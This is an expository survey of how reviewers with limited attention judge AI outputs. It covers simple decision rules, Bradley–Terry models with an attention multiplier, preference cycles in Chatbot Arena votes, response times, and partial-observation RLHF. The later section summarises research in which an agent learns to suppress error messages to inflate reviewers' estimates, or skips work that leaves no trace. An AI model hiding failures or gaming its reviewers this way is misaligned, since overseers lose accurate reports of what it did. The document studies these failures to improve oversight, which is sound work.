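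In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek examined 51 real datasets and found that noncompensatory weights were common. Two other patterns that make a choice easy were also common. In dominance, one option is at least as good as its rival on every feature. In cumulative dominance, one option's running total never falls behind its rival's as features are added in order of importance. These three patterns often let a simple rule match the accuracy of a full weighted sum, and occasionally beat it.

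Take-the-best moves to the next feature on the list only when two replies tie on the one before. If reviewers mark safety, the first feature, from 0 to 100 instead of yes or no, two replies will rarely tie, and the rule amounts to ranking by safety alone. It would then rank a reply marked 81 for safety above one marked 80 that is far better on every other feature.

### Adding up with crude weights

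A reviewer who can read several features but doesn't know their exact importance can weight them equally. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), compared this method with expert judgement and with multiple regression, which estimates the best weights from past cases. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the actual outcomes. For regression, the correlation is for cases not used to estimate the weights.

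| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of Illinois students, judged by fellow students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students, judged by admissions staff | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights did as well as the judges or better, as long as each weight had the correct sign. The Oregon comparison is the weakest of the three because the judges' figure comes from only 23 students. All of them had been good enough to be admitted, so there were smaller differences among them for the judges' ratings to predict.

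Exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same features tend to agree. Dawes gives the example of two independent features, X and Y, for which the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even though they reverse the features' importance. By the pairwise formula, two reviewers who used these sums would agree on about 80% of pairs. If X and Y correlated at −0.5, they would agree on only 67%. Dawes therefore limits the result to features that do not correlate negatively. The result also requires that a higher mark on a feature is better whatever the other marks are.

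Dawes concludes that experts know what to look for but are poor at combining what they find. In one study Dawes cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The doctors' overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

*Fast and effective* gives a more favourable picture of people's ability to combine marks. In that study, 26 people chose between pairs of job candidates, given each candidate's marks on three to five dimensions and the weight of each dimension. They took about 1.5 seconds per choice and were right about 86% of the time. The researchers classified 59% of them as weighing all the dimensions and 29% as using take-the-best. But these people were given every mark and weight. A reviewer of the painkiller reply has to check whether a dose is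 right before giving it a mark, which takes far longer than 1.5 seconds.

These results favour asking reviewers for separate marks and adding them with a formula. That works only if reviewers judge each criterion separately, but the evaluators Oliveira and colleagues studied often based a mark for one criterion on another.

### The contest over 20 datasets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested these rules on 20 real datasets, covering topics such as house prices, school drop-out rates and how long mammals sleep. For each pair of objects, a rule predicted which ranked higher, such as which of two houses had sold for more. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports the averages. "Minimalist" is take-the-best with the features in random order.

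| Rule | Features looked up, of 7.7 on average | Correct on the data used for learning | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fits the known cases best but loses nine percentage points on new ones. It overfits, which means it treats chance patterns in the learning sample as real ones. In predicting school drop-out, regression fell from 72% to 54%, while take-the-best fell only from 65% to 60% (Collins, *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*).

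Take-the-best's lead is small, and it depends on the researchers' choice to reduce each measurement to "above the median" or "below the median". Hogarth and Karelaia note that take-the-best and regression tied at 76% when the researchers used the exact values.

The more serious criticism came in 2018, when Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the same 20 datasets in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. On house prices, take-the-best was more accurate than regression when both learned from 20 comparisons, but less accurate when both learned from 100. Dawes had already warned that regression needs some 15 to 20 cases per feature before its weights predict better than equal weights.

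Parpart and colleagues also proved that the simple rules are extreme versions of regression. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assumption made before seeing the data, and a stronger prior takes more data to overturn. Their first model assumes that the direction of each feature's effect is known (for example, that extra size never lowers a house's price) and has a prior that pulls all the weights towards zero. The model behaves like ordinary regression when this prior is very weak, but when it is infinitely strong, the data no longer affect the relative weights and every feature counts equally. A second model learns the directions from the data and has a prior that plays down correlations between features. When that prior is infinitely strong, the model becomes take-the-best or equal weighting, depending on how it turns the results into a choice.

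In both models, a prior of intermediate strength gave the best predictions in all 20 datasets. Parpart and colleagues conclude that ignoring information is rarely if ever the best policy, and that it is better to give it less weight. In their first model, where every method had the correct direction of each feature from the start, ordinary regression did better than equal weights, so some of regression's errors in the original result had come from getting directions wrong.

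Later comparisons suggest that the simple rules perform well, but not exceptionally well. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared them with powerful machine-learning methods on 56 datasets and found them a few percentage points behind the best method on average. In *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019), a probabilistic version of take-the-best beat logistic regression on three of four datasets. On the fourth, about mileage, logistic regression did better except with the smallest learning sample.

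In all these contests, the computer was given every feature value and had to learn the weights from a few examples. A reviewer has to spend effort reading each feature, but in this section's model the weights are known, so an extra feature read correctly can only help. The contests are therefore good evidence that a reviewer loses little by skipping minor features, but they give no reason to think that a reviewer who could read more without extra effort would do better to read less.

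In Hogarth and Karelaia's simulations, the most accurate rule differed between settings. They fitted each rule to ten cases with five features and tested it on ten new ones. When the features were almost independent, with an average correlation of 0.1, the single best feature ordered 72% of new pairs correctly, equal weights 82% and regression 84%. In another setting, with an average correlation of 0.6, the single best feature ordered 80% correctly, equal weights 67% and regression 78%. The outcome was also somewhat less predictable in the second setting, so the correlation doesn't explain the whole difference. But when features overlap that much, equal weighting mostly adds weaker versions of what the best feature already measures.

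### Picking the best of many replies

Developers often need only the best reply, not a full ranking. If they draw n replies at random and inspect them fully, the winner will on average lie some number of standard deviations above the mean, which can be called Eₙ. For n = 16, Eₙ is 1.77. If they choose by partial score instead, the winner's S is 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. But V = ρS + e, and choosing by S leaves e at its average of zero. The expected gain in intended value is therefore

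gain = ρ × Eₙ

If a reviewer reads only two of ten equal, independent features in each of 16 replies, ρ is 0.45 and the gain is about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 1.8 for reading all ten. All of the gain comes from the two checked features, and the other eight are no better than in a reply picked at random. To match the full inspection of 16 replies, the reviewer would have to read two features in about 15,000 replies.

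A reviewer could also use the same time to read more features in fewer replies. Reading two features in each of 16 replies means 32 readings. If every reading takes equally long, the reviewer could instead read four features in each of eight replies, for a gain of 0.90, or all ten features in each of three, for a gain of 0.85. Reading four features is best in this example, but not by much.

Correlations between the features change these figures considerably. At a correlation of +0.3, the reply ranked best of 16 on two features gains 1.33 standard deviations, and the unread features improve too. At −0.1, it gains only 0.26, and each unread feature gets worse by about a quarter of its own standard deviation. This decline happens without any model being trained, because the clearest and most complete reply tends to be worse in other ways.

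Rare, serious errors need separate treatment. Suppose 5% of the replies give a dangerous dose, and this error is unrelated to completeness and clarity. The reply ranked best on those two features then has a 5% chance of giving a dangerous dose, whether it was chosen from 16 replies or 16,000.

### Replies written to please the reviewer

The model assumes that nobody wrote the replies with the ranking in mind. If the writer knows what the reviewer checks, or is an AI already trained on similar judgements, clear writing may no longer correlate with correct doses. The correlation can turn negative if polishing takes time or space away from checking doses.

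Polishing also makes replies more alike on the checked features. Suppose every writer improves the two checked features until they vary half as much as before, while the other eight stay the same. The replies are all better but harder to rank, with ρ falling from 0.45 to 0.24 and accuracy from 65% to 58%.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI evaluation, describes an extreme case. Each worked solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each with one valid and one flawed solution. A longer rubric about the final answer cannot separate the two, but a second judge who reads only the reasoning can. If every writer has learned to give the right answer, the first judge can only guess which of two solutions has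 valid reasoning.

Dawes's condition that more is always better is also doubtful for such replies. Extra warnings make the painkiller advice safer up to a point, but if there are too many, the patient may miss the one about his blood-pressure drug. A reviewer who rewards completeness no matter how long the reply is will then rank the longest replies too high, even after counting the warnings correctly.

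The weighted sum is questionable when a single fault can ruin a reply. Under equal weights, excellent clarity, tone and layout can outweigh a dangerous dose, which few patients would accept. A very large weight on safety brings the sum closer to what people want, but the reviewer must then inspect the safety feature and assess it accurately.

The quality of the writing may also affect how accurately the reviewer reads. The errors in the restaurant experiment were all easy to see, and Chen and colleagues propose testing next whether a persuasive account can keep reviewers from noticing a less obvious one. If it can, the reviewer's mistakes will depend on how well the account is written, and the correlations for hurried reading can no longer simply be multiplied.

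A developer can measure how much accuracy remains. Careful reviewers examine a random sample of pairs in full, and the developer calculates the share p on which the quick reviewers chose the same reply. If the normal model holds, ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)), so agreement on 70% of pairs means a correlation of about 0.59. The sample has to come from the replies the developer now wants to rank, because last year's writers may not yet have known what the reviewers would check.

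## What can a model learn from comparisons made with limited attention?

A reviewer's accuracy is easy to calculate from which features the reviewer reads and how much each one matters, but a developer who trains a reward model usually knows neither. The developer has to infer what the replies are worth from a record of which reply each reviewer chose. Xing shows how far that is possible when reviewers overlook some of what matters, and most of the results are discouraging.

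### The attention multiplier

Xing adds two quantities to the Bradley–Terry model. When a reviewer compares reply A with reply B,

log odds of choosing A = η + β × Δ

Δ is the intended value of A minus that of B. The attention multiplier β ≥ 0 measures how strongly this difference affects the choice. The default η covers everything that pushes reviewers towards A regardless of the replies' values, such as A's position on the screen or a familiar layout. With η = 0 and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

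In the painkiller example, the reply with the false dose was two points worse than its rival, yet 73% of hurried reviewers preferred it, which corresponds to log odds of 1. If β is 0.1, the difference in value contributes only −0.2 to the log odds, and a default of 1.2 in favour of the tidier reply accounts for the result. Without a default, inattention could reduce the better reply's advantage to zero but could not make most reviewers prefer the worse one.

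Suppose 52.5% of reviewers prefer A to B, which corresponds to log odds of 0.1. A may be a tenth of a point better, with reviewers fully sensitive to the difference (β = 1). Xing calls such a pair hard because close. Or A may be two points better, with reviewers barely noticing the difference (β = 0.05), which makes the pair hard because hidden. The fitted gap is 0.1 in both cases, so if A is two points better because B contains a dangerous dose, a reward model trained on these choices will barely penalise the dose.

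The equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory about people who decide how much to find out before they choose. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such a person picks among several options. In Xing's version, the reviewer examines the replies in whatever way maximises

expected payoff − κ × information acquired

where κ is the cost of each unit of information. The solution has the same form as Xing's equation, with β = 1/κ and a default that reflects what the reviewer expected before looking. A missing paragraph is cheap to notice, so β is high. To notice a false maximum dose, the reviewer has to look it up, so β is low.

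Xing treats the equation as an assumption motivated by the theory, because the derivation gives the reviewer's log odds for one particular set of facts, not the average over all the facts that might have held. The equation's exact shape also depends on Shannon's measure of information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other measures lead to other choice models. Xing also assumes that the reviewer's payoff matches the developer's criterion, but a contractor paid per comparison may lose nothing by missing a false dose. In practice, β combines the effects of attention, effort and skill.

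### When one score can explain the choices

Some patterns of choice do not fit a single score per reply. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce all the log odds if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons (A with B, B with C and C with A). If the log odds are differences of scores, the sum is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), which is zero. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, one can set C's score to zero and find any other score by adding log odds along any chain of comparisons that ends at C, because all such chains give the same answer.

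For example, suppose 73% of reviewers prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Both log odds are 1, so for scores to fit, the log odds of A over C must be 2, which means 88% must prefer A to C. If only 73% do, no scores fit, even though the majorities are consistent.

When β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the loops sum to zero and the fitted scores are the intended values multiplied by β, so the ranking is correct. The loops generally don't sum to zero when β differs from pair to pair.

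The test can only detect attention that varies from one comparison to another, so loops can sum to zero even when reviewers judge poorly. Xing points out that a steady preference for concise answers or familiar formats passes the test, because it acts like a fixed bonus added to each reply's score. Reviewers who check only completeness and clarity in every comparison also pass. Their log odds are differences in a two-feature score, so the loops cancel exactly and the reward model perfectly learns that score, on which the other eight features have no effect.

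### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

Developers fit Bradley–Terry scores without first checking the loops in the comparisons. Xing shows that when the log odds are small, the fit is close to a weighted least-squares projection. This projection finds the scores whose differences are closest to the observed log odds, giving more weight to pairs that reviewers compared more often. It discards what the scores cannot represent, which Xing calls the cyclic part.

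That can reverse a ranking. Let A, B and C have intended values 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults, and let the log odds be ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. The multipliers are therefore ε, ε/2 and 5ε. The majority picks the better reply in every pair. If reviewers compare all three pairs equally often and C's score is fixed at zero, the fit minimises

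(r(A) − r(B) − ε)² + (r(A) − ε)² + (r(B) − 5ε)²

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2r(A) − r(B) = 2ε and 2r(B) − r(A) = 4ε. The solution is r(A) = 8ε/3 and r(B) = 10ε/3, so B's fitted score is higher than A's.

Xing checked that the reversal also occurs without the approximation. At ε = 0.4, for example, 60% of reviewers prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times, B 128 times and C 52 times. When every pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the order of total wins, and B ranks first because it beats C so often.

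This could happen if C is a copy of B with one paragraph missing. The omission is obvious when B and C are side by side. A covers the same material in a different order, so a reviewer comparing it with either B or C has to read both replies closely to see that A is better.

The reversal in this example requires very uneven attention. With these values, and assuming small log odds and equally frequent comparisons, the fit reverses A and B only if the multiplier for B and C is more than twice the sum of the other two. If both of A's pairs have the same multiplier, the one for B and C must be more than four times as large. The outcome also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If reviewers compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first. More votes in the original proportions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong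 order.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that keeps the cyclic part of preferences by adding a second component to Bradley–Terry scores. Such a model could predict these votes better, but it would still be predicting votes, which reflect what reviewers noticed.

### Why choices alone cannot reveal what reviewers overlooked

Xing proves that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to estimate β and η from the same choices and correct for them. For any values of the replies and any multipliers, each default can be set to whatever is left over, so that the result fits the choices exactly. The table shows two explanations of the votes above, in which opposite rankings are true.

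| Comparison | Observed log odds | If A is worth 2, B 1 and C 0 | If A is worth 0, B 1 and C 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.4 | β = 0.4, no default | β = 0.1, default 0.5 |
| A over C | 0.4 | β = 0.2, no default | β = 0.1, default 0.6 |
| B over C | 2.0 | β = 2, no default | β = 0.1, default 2.1 |

The developer can't tell which of these explanations is right by collecting more votes or training a larger reward model. If the developer is sure there are no defaults, the majorities do reveal the order of the replies, and counting them would have ranked A first. But they don't reveal the size of the gaps, so A could be slightly or enormously better than B.

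Economists have had the same difficulty studying shoppers and voters. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) note in *Time will tell* that inferring preferences from noisy choices requires assumptions about the noise.

Changing how reviewers work can supply the missing information. A developer can randomly swap the positions of the two replies, which averages out any default due to position, though not one due to layout. The developer can also give a sample of evenly split pairs to pharmacists with reference books. If the pharmacists also split near 50–50, the replies are probably about equally good, but if they split 90–10, the original reviewers missed something.

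Another option is to bring in a second judge. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own β. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the human's choice, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. Suspect choices therefore count for less. The researchers tested this on questions with known answers, using simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, and the trained models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without the adjustment. This is consistent with Xing's proof, because the AI judge's opinion comes from outside the choices and the researchers tuned k and θ on examples with known answers. For the painkiller reply, the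 method would help only if the AI judge realised that the reviewer had missed the dose.

### How many labels inattention costs

Even a developer who knows β and η has to pay for low attention. A label from an evenly split pair is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and in the standard model such labels are the most informative about the gap between two replies. Some methods for choosing which pairs to show reviewers therefore favour close calls. But if β is zero, the label really is a coin toss. In Xing's model, the Fisher information in one label, a standard measure of how precisely it pins down Δ, is

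β² × q(1 − q)

where q is the probability of choosing A. Halving β cuts the information to at most a quarter when the pair is near an even split. Strong defaults also waste labels, because they push q towards 0 or 1. When β is unknown as well, a label gives information only about the product βΔ.

Suppose a developer knows that one of two replies is better by exactly one point and wants to find out which, with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of independent labels n. For a gap of δ points and an error rate of α,

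n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

With δ = 1 and α = 0.05, the bound is about 3.2/β², which is four labels at β = 1 and more than 300 at β = 0.1. No method can do better, and a simple majority vote needs 11 labels at β = 1 and about 1,080 at β = 0.1.

Xing extends the argument to a developer who must pick the correct reward function from a finite list. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length and, when attention is low, in proportion to 1/β². Suppose the list has 1,024 equally likely reward functions, and any two of them disagree about a pair of outputs by at most two points, with one scoring the first output one point better than the second and the other scoring it one point worse. Achieving a 5% error rate then takes at least 13 labels at β = 1 and nearly 1,200 at β = 0.1. The bound still holds if the developer chooses each pair based on earlier answers, so careful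 selection helps only if it finds pairs on which reviewers notice more.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a limit that more data cannot lower at all. Suppose a person may want any of M different things, all equally likely, and acting on the wrong one costs at least L. The person sends one feedback message, which carries at most C units of information about what they want. Then

average loss ≥ L × (1 − (C + log 2) / log M)

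whenever the right-hand side is positive. C depends on how well the person can judge and how well they can express the judgement, whichever is worse. With 1,024 possibilities and a single yes-or-no answer, C is at most one bit, and the average loss is at least 80% of L. To reach 5%, the message would have to carry at least 8.5 bits.

The formula doesn't include the number of training examples because Cao's learner must work out each new target from one message and its context. The learner can learn from millions of other messages how people express their wishes, but not what this person wants today. If many messages concern the same target, they can together carry far more information than C, and the limit may disappear. Reward modelling is usually closer to this case, since many reviewers label replies according to one standard, so Xing's bound is more relevant there. Cao also assumes that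 the M targets are clearly distinct and that the reviewers' capacity stays fixed, so longer reviews or better tools would change the limit. Cao does not measure C for real reviewers, so the formula does not yet give a practical number.

### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for uneven attention in 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, treating each language model as one item. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

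Chance alone can keep the log odds around a loop from summing to zero. To allow for this, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated 2,000 sets of votes from them. For each set, Xing measured the cyclic part as a share of the total squared log odds, weighted by the number of votes. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and only 5% of them exceeded 3.5%. The share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008). A single score per model, together with chance, therefore cannot explain all the variation in win rates.

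After a rough correction for noise, the misfit is very small, with the best scores losing about 0.0013 bits per comparison. By Xing's formula for small log odds, this loss is one eighth of the average squared cyclic log odds, so the predicted win rate of evenly matched models is typically off by about two percentage points. A single score works well for ranking models by average popularity. The loops for individual replies could be much further from zero, but nobody can check this because each reply in a large preference dataset usually appears in only one comparison.

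The result also depends on how Xing handles ties. When each tie counts as half a win for both models, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the effect weakens further if pairs with few decisive votes are included. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give a reason to leave ties out. In three sets of arena votes, they found that ignoring ties when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes, ties included, by a relative 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Ties were about a third more likely on very easy questions and on questions with objective answers, but were hardly related to how close the two models' ratings were, so a tie is poor evidence that two models are equally good. But dropping ties can discard the comparisons in which hidden differences matter most, because a voter who misses a false dose may well declare a tie.

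Disagreement between raters can cause loops, as uneven attention can. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three raters. One ranks the options a > b > c, another b > c > a, and the third c > a > b. Each rater is consistent, but by two votes to one they prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

Pooled votes can fail this test even when voters don't disagree. Suppose half the voters follow a single score on which A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, while the other half vote at random. Together they prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time. If a single score explained these votes, they would prefer A to C 83% of the time, but they do so only 74% of the time. The log-odds around the loop therefore don't sum to zero, even though the careless voters are spread evenly over all pairs. Xing acknowledges that pooling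 voters and prompts could explain the Arena result, so the test rejects a single score without showing that attention is the reason. It also can't show that the fitted ranking is wrong, because nobody knows the models' intended values.

### What response times add

To measure β directly, researchers need comparisons in which they know the true gap. Xing found such data in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017). In that experiment, twenty-five people looked at pairs of tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle, 31,854 times in all. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the gap between the bars in every trial, on a scale from 0 to 3.

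Estimated sensitivity (β) varied sixfold, from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. At a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%. For very small gaps, one label from the most sensitive person carries as much information as 36 from the least sensitive. The three-item example requires sensitivity to differ between pairs rather than between people, but differences between people can have this effect because reviewers in preference datasets typically judge different pairs.

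The experiment also tracked where people looked. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step of real difference. In Xing's equation this acts as a default. The association doesn't prove that looking affects choosing, because people may look longer at a bar they are already leaning towards. But Tavares and colleagues also manipulated attention directly, and this biased choices as their theory predicted.

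A choice showed which bar was better but almost nothing about how much better. Response times provided some of that missing information. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, compared with 0.0001 bits for a choice. Identifying one of four sizes exactly can take up to two bits, so a developer would still need many response times to learn much.

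Psychologists explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates noisily until it reaches a threshold on one side or the other. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version with two formulas. If r is the strength of the evidence for A and a is the threshold,

log odds of choosing A = 2ar

average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

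For nearly equal options, the average decision time is close to a². Without decision times, we are left with the Bradley–Terry model, with r multiplied by 2a. A 52.5% split could then come from a careful reviewer with weak evidence (a = 1, r = 0.05) or a hasty one with stronger evidence (a = 0.1, r = 0.5). Their choices look the same, but the hasty reviewer decides about 100 times faster.

These formulas also suggest when slower reviews are worthwhile. Doubling the threshold doubles the multiplier and cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter, but each close decision takes four times as long, so the total time stays the same. Looking up a dose is different because the reviewer learns nothing about it until they open the reference book, and then learns everything at once. For such hidden errors, a few slow reviews can be more useful than any number of quick ones.

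Response times could also help when reviewers have different values. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of a crowd, even if each person is anonymous and makes only one choice. Choices alone cannot reveal it because they don't show how much each person cares. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a similar result for models that infer a new group's values from a few examples. Both proofs assume that everyone uses the same threshold. If one reviewer is hastier than another, the method overestimates how strong the hastier reviewer's preferences are.

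The evidence from real text is less encouraging. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers that, unusually, includes response times. They compared times only within each worker, because some people work faster than others, but still found that the times did not help show how strong a preference was. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength. Reading time is probably another problem, since most of the time recorded for a three-page reply may be spent reading it. Sawarni and colleagues, who tested their method on images, note that the time people need to take in the options can depend on the text.

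Agreement between workers was more useful. When Kaufmann and colleagues treated unanimous choices as stronger preferences than split ones, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by three percentage points. But in Xing's model, agreement depends on the product βΔ and on the default, so it cannot distinguish a small difference from one that everyone overlooked.

Response times also can't reveal an error that the reviewer didn't notice. In the drift-diffusion model, r is the strength of the evidence that the reviewer perceives. The people in the bar experiment could see everything they needed, and only had difficulty judging it. But a reviewer who reads the false dose without suspicion perceives no evidence against the reply, and takes as long to choose as they would if both replies were equally good.

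## Can the learning method correct for what reviewers did not see?

A developer who knows what the reviewers saw, and what they assumed about the rest, may be able to correct their judgements afterwards. The reviewers work as before, and the developer changes only the formula that turns their choices into scores. The developer can't tell from the choices alone what reviewers overlooked, so every such correction needs outside knowledge about the reviewers, the outputs or both.

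### Hidden errors and wasted effort

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reviewers who see only part of what an AI did. In its examples, an AI agent installs software by typing commands, and the reviewer reads only the log. In the paper's model, the reviewer gives a probability to each course of events that could have produced the log and judges the log by the average value. The reviewer's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these averages in place of the true values. Standard RLHF uses the averages as if they were the true values and trains the agent to raise them.

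In one example, the agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and now tries to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. Success earns another 10 points, and an openly reported failure loses 5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. A hidden failure loses 6 points, because the reviewer dislikes concealment as well as failure. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the reviewer thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure or never tried.

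| What happened | True value | Reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent did not try | 1 | −2 |

Suppose the installation works half the time. An agent that shows its errors averages 3.5 points, and the reviewer estimates this correctly. An agent that hides them averages 3 but seems to average 4.5, so RLHF trains the agent to hide errors. Hiding errors gets the higher estimate unless the reviewer is more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the reviewer scores the agent higher and also overestimates it more. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

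The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value and the reviewer underestimates its performance less. Suppose an agent has installed Python and could add NumPy, a numerical library. Success earns 5 points, a visible failure loses 1, and the two are equally likely. A successful installation normally leaves no message. The agent can switch on a detailed log that proves success, but reading it annoys the reviewer, which subtracts 1 point. The table gives each option's average value compared with having Python alone, for a suspicious reviewer and a trusting one. When the log is silent, the suspicious reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed, and the trusting one thinks there is a 90% chance.

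| Agent's choice | True average | Suspicious reviewer's estimate | Trusting reviewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy quietly | 2.0 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The suspicious reviewer's feedback trains the agent to produce needless logs, while the trusting reviewer's feedback trains it to skip the work. No level of trust in between makes the quiet installation look best, because a successful one looks the same as skipping the work and a failed one shows the reviewer an error. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if reviewers knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but such reviewers could give correct feedback without reading any log.

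A reviewer's estimate equals the true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. If RLHF settles on behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is worse, reviewers must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that at least one of the two failures must occur in such a case, provided that the same events always produce the same log. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how much value is lost.

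### Working back from known beliefs

Suppose the developer knows that a reviewer who sees a silent log believes there is a 10% chance that NumPy is installed. The reviewer rates that log 0.5 points above the value of Python alone, which the developer can work out from comparisons between other logs. NumPy must therefore be worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 points. With that value, the quiet installation scores highest, although no reviewer ever rated it highly.

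The correction depends on getting the 10% right. A developer who assumed 20% would value NumPy at only 2.5 points and still train the agent to write the detailed log. In this example, any assumption above 12.5% gives the wrong answer. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred values, as long as knowing the beliefs exactly would uniquely determine the values. But the developer here divides by a small probability, which magnifies the error.

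Knowing exactly what reviewers believe is not always enough. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the learning method can infer only an average of the two cases' values from the reviewers' choices. A reward model could assign a very high value to success with errors suppressed, lower the value of success without suppression to compensate, and still fit every choice. Training with that reward model would teach the agent to suppress errors.

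Let G be the list of true values for all possible courses of events, and B the table of probabilities that the reviewer assigns to those courses of events for each log. With unlimited data, the reviewer's choices determine B·G up to a constant. Adding a list D to G leaves the choices unchanged if B·D = 0. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the set of all such lists that could come from adding up rewards step by step. Developers can recover the true values, up to a constant, exactly when the ambiguity contains only zero, which is the case in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one.

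Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated reviewer whose beliefs and choice probabilities they knew exactly. In four versions of the two examples, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while the corrected method found it in three. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody can write down a reviewer's probability for every way a chatbot might have produced three pages of advice. Lang and colleagues suggest that people form expectations about a few relevant features instead, and Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, build a theory on that idea. Each reply x has two lists of numbers. The list λ(x) gives the real strength of each feature, and ε(x) gives the strength that the reviewer believes it has. With a list of weights w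 for how much each feature matters,

intended value = w·λ(x)

reviewer's judgement = w·ε(x)

The painkiller replies are an example of this scheme. Suppose each point of tidiness adds 1 to a reply's value and a false dose subtracts 3. Reply A is tidy but gives a false maximum dose that reviewers don't notice. Reply B is plainer and correct. Reply C is as tidy as A, but its dose is so absurd that every reviewer notices it.

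| Reply | Tidiness | False doses | False doses noticed | Intended value | Reviewer's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The developer learns from A and B alone that reviewers value tidiness, but not how many points they deduct for a false dose. Adding C provides this number, because reviewers prefer A to C by 3 points and the two differ only in the error reviewers notice. A noticed false dose therefore lowers the score by 3 points. A developer who knows that A also contains a false dose can then subtract 3 from A's score and rank it below B.

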